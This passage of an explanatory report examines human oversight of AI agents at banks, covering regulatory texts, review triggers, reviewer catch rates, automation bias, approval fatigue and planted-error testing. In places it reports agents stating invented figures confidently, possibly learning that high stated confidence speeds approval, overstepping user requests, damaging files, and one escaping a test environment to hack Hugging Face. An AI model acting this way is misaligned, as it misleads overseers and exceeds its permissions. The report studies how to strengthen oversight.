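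A failed check should also lead to a review, though perhaps not every time. A person has little to add when an agent fixes a misspelled column name after a crash, but should see which loans an agent added to make a failed loan count pass. A sensible rule might be to send a run to a reviewer whenever the repair changes the number of loans, a definition or a data source. The bank should set its thresholds in advance. The FSB notes that this is generally better than deciding afterwards what counts as good enough, though it can be harder to do for agents.

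Random sampling can find errors that no other trigger anticipates, because it also selects runs that look normal. Suppose the lender's agent produces 500 reports a month and a person reviews 50 chosen at random. If 5% of the reports contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer should find about two a month. The reviewer still has a 13% chance of finding none (0.96⁵⁰), so one clean month is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Sampling won't stop most errors, since 450 reports go out without a review, but it helps the lender estimate how common errors are.

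### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

A bank could review only the runs where the agent reports low confidence in its result. The FSB's draft mentions a low confidence score as one occasion for a person to intervene. This method takes little effort, but it misses the errors that matter most.

An agent that doesn't detect the loans dropped by its inner join has no reason to report doubt. In the sessions Lee and colleagues describe, the agent presented its method as definitive even when the request allowed several, and it reported invented counts as confidently as real ones. They also note that researchers still have no reliable general way to assess the uncertainty of an agent's response.

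Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 runs, and people review only the 100 runs in which it reports low confidence. This is useful, since those runs include 15 of the errors and 100 runs chosen at random would include only about 5. But nobody reviews the runs that contain the other 35 errors, because the agent reported higher confidence in them. An agent that learns from feedback might also learn that stating high confidence gets its work accepted faster.

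Low confidence is therefore a reasonable ground for adding a review, but high confidence shouldn't be a ground for skipping one.

### Which rules are binding

Financial authorities published several texts on human oversight of AI in 2026, but most of them are guidance. The EU's AI Act is binding law, though its oversight duties don't apply yet.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
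| FSB sound practices | Draft June 2026, final text October 2026 | Guidance | AI at all types of financial institution, including agents |
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | April 2026 | Guidance | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework | November 2026 | Resource for bank examiners | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duties postponed to December 2027 | Binding law | High-risk systems, including credit scoring of individuals |

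Guidance can still affect what banks do. In its briefing *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors, although the practices create no new international standard.

### The Financial Stability Board

One of the 12 practices in the FSB's draft is about human oversight. It recommends matching the oversight to how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the use of AI is. It lists approval of every output, intervention on exceptions, limits set in advance, a "kill switch" to halt the system, and a way for customers to appeal against a decision.

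The draft counts oversight as effective only if reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their review decisions and having people who did not help build an AI system monitor it, an approach close to effective challenge.

The FSB also recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors when 5% of reports are wrong should reject about 4% of reports. The chance of 200 approvals in a row would be less than one in a thousand. A bank that sees such a run should find out whether the agent makes far fewer errors than the bank assumed or the reviewer has stopped reading the reports.

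The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it strengthened the recommendations on agents, partly because of feedback on the draft and growing interest from financial institutions. The FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The change is mainly one of emphasis, because the draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, confirms that the intensity of oversight still depends on factors such as risk and autonomy.

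The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems like an improvement. A year of good work gives a manager some reason to expect more from an employee, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that this can happen when agents gain new tools or receive new prompts.

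### The United States

US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve calls the guidance SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers the statistical model that estimates a PD of 7% for segment B of the loan book, but not the agent that chooses the data and runs the model. Even for the statistical model, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC has said it won't criticise a bank for failing to comply. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

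An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. The OCC has since filled part of this gap with a framework for bank examiners, announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary systems.

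According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it describes what an examiner may ask about. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a separate framework for state examiners in September.

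The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend on what happens if a system fails, not on how sophisticated it is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's example that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. For the loan book, giving an agent permission to post the allowance could therefore matter more than replacing its language model.

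Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers based on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from.

Tier 1 is the most critical and includes credit decisions made in real time. Tier 2 includes AI-assisted underwriting in which a person still decides on the loan. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. An agent that drafts the loan book's expected loss would probably not qualify for Tier 4, because it reads borrowers' records. The tiers do not come with fixed controls, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic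 Systems*, so a bank can't look up how many reviews it needs.

The OCC also distinguishes between having a person approve each output and having a person monitor the work who can step in. In both cases, the reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop the work. According to another article in the National Law Review, the OCC warns that an approval that is little more than clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. Capacity is perhaps the easiest of the four requirements to check. For example, someone who approves ten reports a day can't be reviewing them properly if each final review takes six hours.

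None of these US texts legally requires a person to review an agent's work, but other laws still apply. For instance, a lender that refuses an applicant must give notice of its reasons, whether a person or an agent made the decision. Legal 500 notes that the OCC's tiers depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for that notice.

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,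 training and authority.

The Act treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. An agent that scores people applying for loans would fall under Article 14. Agents that estimate the total expected loss on existing loans or draft memos on loans to companies probably would not. A bank may still want to review these agents just as carefully, because the legal category depends on the effect on individuals and not on how much the bank could lose.

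These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Banks in the EU therefore have more time to design their review steps.

### How much review to require

Banks have objected to human review requirements that ignore risk. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, generally supported the FSB's draft but asked it to avoid wording that could seem to require human oversight of every use (GFMA, 2026). For low-risk uses, it argues, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent tests may work better than manual steps that add no value.

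The calculation above supports part of this argument, since a final review can cost more than it saves when someone has already checked the data. Human review can also account for much of an agent's cost. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey finding that human review made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Wei You Pan, who wrote the article, works for the database company MongoDB, which has a commercial interest in wider use of agents, and a customer-service agent may need more or less supervision than one that analyses loans. Still, he reasonably proposes that a bank should be able to name the risk each review step controls and collect evidence on whether the step catches anything.

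Banks also worry that detailed rules will soon be out of date. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that many practices for governing agents are still new and that firms don't apply them uniformly. It asked for descriptions that are concrete enough to use but don't make technical methods overly prescriptive. GFMA adds that international banks face requirements that differ, and sometimes conflict, between countries.

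Lighter review for low-risk uses depends on someone correctly deciding which uses are low-risk. GFMA suggests that business teams could test and monitor lower-risk uses without independent risk control. Those teams benefit from quick approval, so they have a reason to classify their own work as low-risk. An honest classification can also be wrong, as it probably was for Deloitte's AI-completed citations.

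Another argument for stricter review is that an agent's errors can harm people outside the bank. If an agent wrongly refuses 100 good borrowers, the lender loses some interest income, but the borrowers may lose a house or a business. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore choose too little review. The same is true if many banks use the same language model and make the same error at the same time. GFMA itself lists failures that affect many firms at once among the risks that authorities should assess.

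Another argument is that nobody knows the error rates of new agents well enough to rely on the calculation. The Reuters report carried by CNA links policymakers' concern to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A bank estimating the chance of this from past experience would have put it close to zero. For actions that a bank can't undo, a fixed rule requiring human approval is probably safer than relying on an estimate of what the approval is worth.

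Review can be made stricter without adding reviewers. Devin, an independent respondent to the FSB who works on how to verify and reconstruct AI-assisted decisions, asked whether the final practices should specify what evidence such decisions need. If a run record included the tables the reviewer opened, the questions they asked and the changes they made, an auditor could judge whether the review was real, which a signature alone doesn't show.

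The two sides disagree least about high-risk uses. Under the FSB's final text, oversight should be more intensive where the risk is higher, which leaves room for lighter review elsewhere. A bank that wants to drop a review step could first keep it for a random tenth of runs over several months and count the errors reviewers find. Finding almost none would support dropping the step, provided the bank has also checked that the reviewers can spot errors when they occur.

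## How well human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can approve a wrong output or reject a correct one, and both mistakes cost money. Suppose an agent drafts 200 reports in a month and 10 contain an error. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong reports but also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct reports | 19 | 171 | 190 |
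| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Only 6 of the 25 flags point to a real error, and four wrong reports still get through. If someone spends an hour on each flag at the earlier rate of $75, the bank pays $1,875, or about $310 for each error caught.

The 60% is invented, as was the 80% assumed earlier for a data review. Several experiments have produced much lower figures.

### How analysts check an AI's work

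In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company review analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran code. The reviewers could see the code, a plain-language explanation and the data tables from each step. They did 52 reviews, 39 of them on analyses with an error.

In 41 of the 52 reviews, analysts began by following the procedure to see what the AI had done. Many turned to the data only after something looked wrong. One analyst checking a list of top-rated Nivea products saw that the AI had left out the brand "Nivea Men", which is the same mistake as filtering for segment "B" and missing "B2". Others relied on general knowledge. One knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film, and another thought that 2,800 flights a day was too many.

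Reading the AI's explanation first can also mislead reviewers. For a question about how many items bought in November had been returned, the AI counted units when it should have counted distinct products. An analyst used the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should look like, saw that the result matched, and accepted it.

Gu and colleagues set out to study how people check an AI's work, not to measure how often they catch errors. Participants also had favorable conditions for catching errors, since a practice task had already shown them all that the AI could be wrong and nobody had to hurry.

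Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people caught a coding agent's errors. They asked 36 people to write short Python programs with the agent and gave each person six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

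The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and participants fixed 28 of the defects (39%). The table shows the main route to a fix and leaves out two defects that participants fixed in other ways.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
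| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Nearly all participants checked something, but many of their checks could not have found the defect. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

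Participants who missed a defect usually didn't realize it, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects were chosen, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

Suppose a reviewer approves the report on the hypothetical loan book with an expected loss of $2.07 million instead of $2.70 million. The remedy depends on whether the reviewer had too little time, lacked the necessary information or skill, trusted the agent too much, or saw the problem but had no authority or incentive to object.

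Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates the benefit of longer checking.

Reviewers can miss errors because they don't have the information they need to find them. A draft report that gives only the final loss doesn't show that 1,000 loans disappeared. In one session run by Lee and colleagues, the agent didn't save its intermediate results, so a reviewer could not have traced them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists uninformative approval requests as a factor in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Sometimes the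 information is recorded but nobody reads it. In the personal assistant that Wu runs, one component logged that it had stopped filtering, and nobody noticed for five days.

**Skill.** In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. For the loan book, a bank should probably prefer a reviewer who knows credit data to one who uses agents every day.

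A reviewer who trusts the agent because its previous reports were fine may not look for the missing loans, even with the time, tables and training to find them.

**Authority and incentive.** A reviewer may notice the missing loans and approve the report anyway because the board meets in an hour. The experiments provide little evidence about this, since participants could object without upsetting a manager. Incentives do matter, though. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they didn't seem to need as much effort.

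A bank can narrow down why a reviewer missed an error by giving them the same report again. If the reviewer now finds the error with no deadline, time was probably the problem. If they find it once the row counts are added, the problem was missing information. If neither change helps but a colleague finds the error from the same material, the reviewer may need training. The bank should also ask whether the reviewer noticed the error the first time, preferably through someone other than the reviewer's manager.

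### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two types of error that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by refusing a good borrower because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An example would be approving the $2.07 million because every automatic check passed.

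People are more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when rejecting it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Many review screens have this problem because approval takes one click, while a rejection requires a written reason.

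The bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. An experienced credit analyst may therefore do better than the general literature suggests, at least on familiar work when the result matters to them.

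### Why rare errors are missed more often

People find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The classic demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which people looked for a target among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

There are at least two likely reasons. People who rarely find errors learn to stop looking sooner. They also become less willing to flag a report, because most of their flags turn out to be false. If only 2 of the 200 reports were wrong, the reviewer in the opening example would catch about one of them and still flag about 20 correct reports. Only 6% of the flags would be right, compared with 24% before. A reviewer who has investigated dozens of false alarms may well start approving doubtful reports.

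Reading a risk report is different from searching an image, so the effect probably differs in size. But it still suggests that experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Three quarters of Gu and colleagues' reviews concerned a faulty analysis, and two thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment began with faulty code, whereas a bank's reviewer might see one error in 20 reports, or one in 200.

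Dissanayake and colleagues also found weak evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

A better agent can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose an improved agent cuts the number of wrong reports from 10 to 2 in every 200, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The reviewer then misses an average of 1.2 wrong reports instead of 4. The bank is still much better off, but it would have expected only 0.8 if it had assumed the catch rate would stay at 60%.

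### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the best data on how often people approve an agent's actions, because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

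Many people stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so they may have moved from approving every action to stepping in only when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible use of their time.

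People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than the others, so knowing about a risk evidently doesn't ensure careful review. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative. A bank analyst would be doing the same by reading every line of a credit memo but letting the agent open any database it requests.

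You can't tell from an approval rate alone, even the 97%, whether review was careful or careless. The reviewer in the opening example approves 175 of 200 reports, or 87.5%. A colleague who reads nothing and flags every eighth report would have the same approval rate but would catch only one or two of the ten errors. If 3% of an agent's commands were dangerous and users rejected exactly those, they would have reviewed perfectly with a 97% approval rate.

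Long runs of approvals are also ambiguous. In the earlier example, 200 approvals in a row looked suspicious because we assumed that 5% of reports were wrong. If only 0.1% were wrong, a perfect reviewer would have an 82% chance of approving 200 in a row. The approval rate depends on how often the agent is wrong, which is usually what the bank is trying to find out.

Tracking reports after approval can help show how well reviewers catch errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52% of them. A bank could count the approved reports that someone later had to correct, although this misses errors that nobody finds.

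In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, logged typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish participants who resolved a defect from those who missed it. People spent 62% of the time not typing in successful tasks, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart-rate data weren't reliable either.

### A planted dangerous command

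Measuring a catch rate directly requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

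Fatigue and the rare-error effect could each explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. They all worked in a test environment, so approving a destructive command put nothing of theirs at risk. People protecting their own files, or a bank's, would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic classifier that replaces most of these requests.

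The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

This result doesn't justify removing careful reviewers. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The company acknowledged that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It also said the classifier doesn't replace such review for high-stakes systems.

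### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. People working with an AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This contradicts a common defence of human review, that a person and an AI together must outperform either alone.

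Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. Combinations also lost ground mainly in tasks that required a decision, as approving a credit report does, and did better in tasks that involved creating something.

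These experiments predate today's agents, and their average covers tasks as different as medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, so it doesn't predict what will happen at a bank. Requiring an analyst and an agent together to outperform the better of the two may also be too strict a test, because a bank often can't know in advance which one is better at a new task.

How a bank combines the two decisions also matters. A person who can overrule the classifier in both directions can undo correct blocks. If either one can block an action, together they catch at least as many dangerous actions as the better of the two would alone, as long as working together doesn't make the person less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, blocking whatever either one rejected would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, only slightly more than the classifier's 937. The disadvantage is that this rule also combines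 the false alarms from both.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Weak human review can be worse than none if it leads people to accept a bad system. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person has the final word, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

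In lending, for example, a bank might know that its scoring agent treats some applicants unfairly, and defend the agent by pointing out that a loan officer has to approve every refusal. If the officer catches one unfair refusal in seven, the review doesn't protect the other six applicants, but it still gives the bank less reason to fix the agent.

One could reasonably reply that Green's evidence shows the failure of badly designed review, and that people can do much better under other conditions. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the second three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise. Participants recognised the defect more often when they checked, though they didn't check more often. A person also found most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant.

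Green's proposal is compatible with this answer. He would let an agency rely on human oversight if it first had evidence that the oversight worked, and if the public could examine and approve the agency's reasons. The disagreement is therefore about who has to prove what, and Green seems right on this. Because catch rates can be as low as 14%, a bank shouldn't count a review step as a safeguard until it has tested that step. The OCC's warning about approvals that are little more than a click supports the same conclusion.

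### Remedies for weak review

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely on an AI less blindly if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A reviewer can write down a rough expectation first, without repeating the whole analysis. For example, if last quarter's loss was $2.70 million and the loan book has hardly changed, any figure below $2.50 million needs an explanation, so the report with $2.07 million stands out. The expectation has to come from somewhere other than the agent, or the reviewer will repeat the mistake of the analyst who based it on the AI's own explanation.

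**Showing evidence beside each claim.** According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A fluent paragraph about the lender's improving credit quality gives the reviewer nothing to check. A line beside the expected loss that reads "10,000 loans before the join, 9,000 after" takes seconds to check and shows that the join dropped 1,000 loans. A confidence score doesn't help in this way because the reviewer can't verify it.

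**Smaller review units.** Reviewers can't examine a large change properly. Lee and colleagues' agent wrote a new 475-line script to change one filter, so a reviewer would have had to read the whole script to find the part that mattered. But dividing the work too finely produces hundreds of approval requests, which people stop reading. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of damage, and some users had turned it on to avoid the requests. A good unit for the loan book might be one decision that a credit analyst would recognise, such as "leave out loans with no collateral record".

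Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about each action let through 40% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the requests they saw from 18 to 11 on average, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they usually approved when asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns designers not to read repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue.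 A bank that wants a firm limit should forbid the action outright.

If reviewers get worse as a session goes on, they should take turns or switch tasks. The decline in Anthropic's experiment gives some support for this, but it doesn't show that a fresh reviewer would have caught more. Rotation can also lose useful knowledge. Someone who has reviewed the loan book for a year may remember that it includes unsecured loans, but a newcomer won't. Changing reviewers every hour or two while keeping the same small group for the year would preserve most of that knowledge.

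**Comments from a second AI.** An AI can review the work first and pass its comments to the human reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received such comments. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The comments had redirected their attention. In a risk analysis, a reviewer who spends time on the AI's remarks about rounding and column titles has less time to find out why 1,000 loans are missing.

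### Planting known errors in the review queue

A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding reports with deliberate errors to their normal work. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. For the loan book, the bank could alter a copy of a correct report so that the join drops 1,000 loans, and record whether the reviewer notices.

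The bank can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose it plants 50 errors over several months and the reviewer finds 30 of them, or 60%. If the reviewer also finds 6 real errors in that time, there were probably about 10, so the reviewer missed about 4. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A planted loss of $2,700 would be too easy to find and would make the reviewer look better than they are.

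Planting only a few errors gives a very rough estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 6 of 10, the true catch rate could be between 26% and 88%. With 30 of 50, the range is 45–74%. Most banks would therefore have to combine results from several reviewers or wait months before drawing conclusions. Planting decoys as well, such as harmlessly reordered rows, shows how often reviewers raise false alarms. Without decoys, a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

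Planted errors may also improve the review itself. Adding 10 reports with planted errors to 200 reports, 10 of which have real errors, raises the error rate from 5% to 9.5%, which should weaken the rare-error effect. Reviewers who know they will be tested also have a reason to keep looking. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suspected a trap after seeing the first results and checked more thoroughly from then on. Telling reviewers promptly about each error they miss would help them learn what to look for.

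A planted report must never reach the finance department, so the software should withdraw it as soon as the reviewer decides, whatever the decision. Reviewers may also resent the tests or hide their doubts if managers use the scores to punish them. It would be better to use the scores to improve the review step. For example, the bank could show row counts with a random half of the planted reports. If reviewers catch 70% with the counts and 40% without, the bank has learned that missing information was the main problem and that one extra line in each report can fix it.

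## How scales, colours and risk matrices mislead

A reviewer can confirm every number in a report and still approve a chart that misleads readers. This matters because charts persuade people. *Data Visualization for Human Rights Advocacy* (Rall, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which charts changed the views of people with no strong prior opinion more than tables of the same data did. A committee member who hasn't yet formed a view of the loan book is in a similar position.

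### The lie factor

Suppose the default rate rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. On a bar chart that starts at zero, the second bar is a tenth taller than the first. If the axis starts at 2.9%, the first bar represents 0.1 percentage points and the second 0.4, so the second is four times as tall.

Edward Tufte, who wrote influential books on chart design, proposed a measure of this distortion:

Lie factor = change shown in the chart ÷ change in the data

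The bar grows by 300% and the default rate by 10%, so the lie factor is 30. A chart with a factor of 1 shows the change in proportion, and one with a factor below 1 understates it.

The calculation is simpler for bars. If the first bar's value is v and the axis starts at b, the lie factor is v ÷ (v − b). The second bar's value cancels out, so a reviewer needs only v and b.

| Axis starts at | Height of second bar relative to first | Lie factor |
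|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 times | 1 |
| 2.0% | 1.3 times | 3 |
| 2.5% | 1.6 times | 6 |
| 2.9% | 4 times | 30 |

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of a tax rate in which the second bar is six times as tall as the first. The rate rose by only 13%, so the chart's lie factor is about 38.

Circles can distort in the same way. Segment A of the hypothetical loan book owes $160 million and segment B owes $40 million, so A is four times as large. If an agent draws A's circle four times as wide as B's, A's circle has 16 times the area. A is then 300% larger than B in the data but 1,500% larger on the page, a lie factor of 5.

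A lie factor of 1 doesn't guarantee a useful chart. On a chart 10 centimetres high with an axis from 0% to 100%, the bars for the two default rates would be 3.0 and 3.3 millimetres high. The proportions are right, but few readers would notice the rise, which means 30 more defaults and $270,000 more in expected loss.

### Experiments on distorted axes

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) tested four common chart distortions. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart software company Infogram, reports that 330 people took part and that the charts showed access to safe drinking water in invented towns.

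| Distortion | What the researchers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cut axis | Started a bar chart at 80% instead of zero | Exaggerates the difference between towns |
| Area | Drew circles out of proportion to the data | Exaggerates the difference between towns |
| Aspect ratio | Stretched the time axis of a line chart | Makes an improvement look slower |
| Inverted axis | Turned the vertical axis upside down | Makes an improvement look like a decline |

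Rall and colleagues, some of whom worked on the experiment, report that people who saw an exaggerated chart tended to accept the exaggerated message. The inverted axis deceived people at a very high rate. It is probably the easiest of the four to catch, since a reviewer only has to check which end of the axis has the larger numbers.

*A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) repeated the test of the cut axis with 75 people for each version of the chart. Participants rated how much better access to water was in one town than in the other, from 1 (slightly better) to 5 (substantially better). The average rating was 1.61 with the full axis and 2.81 with the cut axis. A quarter of the people who saw the cut axis chose 5.

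Two more groups could switch between the versions by holding down a control. People who started with the cut axis and then saw the full one gave an average answer of 1.88, significantly lower than the average for people who saw only the cut axis. The average was 2.12 for people who started with the full axis, which was not significantly different from the average for the cut axis alone. A bank could therefore add a full-axis version to any chart with a cut axis, though this may not remove the whole effect.

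Education offered little protection in this experiment, but people with better visual skills or more experience with charts gave lower answers. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that even PhD students in quantitative fields were misled, though slightly less than humanities PhD students when neither group had been warned about cut axes. Mathematicians on a risk committee would probably still overestimate the rise from 3.0% to 3.3%.

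Starting a chart's axis above zero exaggerated change about as much on line charts as on bar charts in a study by Correll and colleagues. Many chart experts, however, consider this acceptable on a line chart, because lines show values by position and bars show them by length. In the study, 40 people each rated 48 bar and line charts on a five-point scale for how different the values were or how quickly they changed. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the ratings by 0.36 points on average, and starting it at 50% raised them further.

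A second experiment tested two visible warnings on charts with 32 people: bars with a gap drawn through them and the axis, and bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither significantly reduced the exaggeration.

Correll and colleagues' third experiment is the most relevant to a bank. In it, 25 people read the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They did not reliably overestimate the numerical change, but they still rated it as larger when more of the axis was missing. Printing "3.0%" and "3.3%" above the bars may therefore not be enough to correct the impression.

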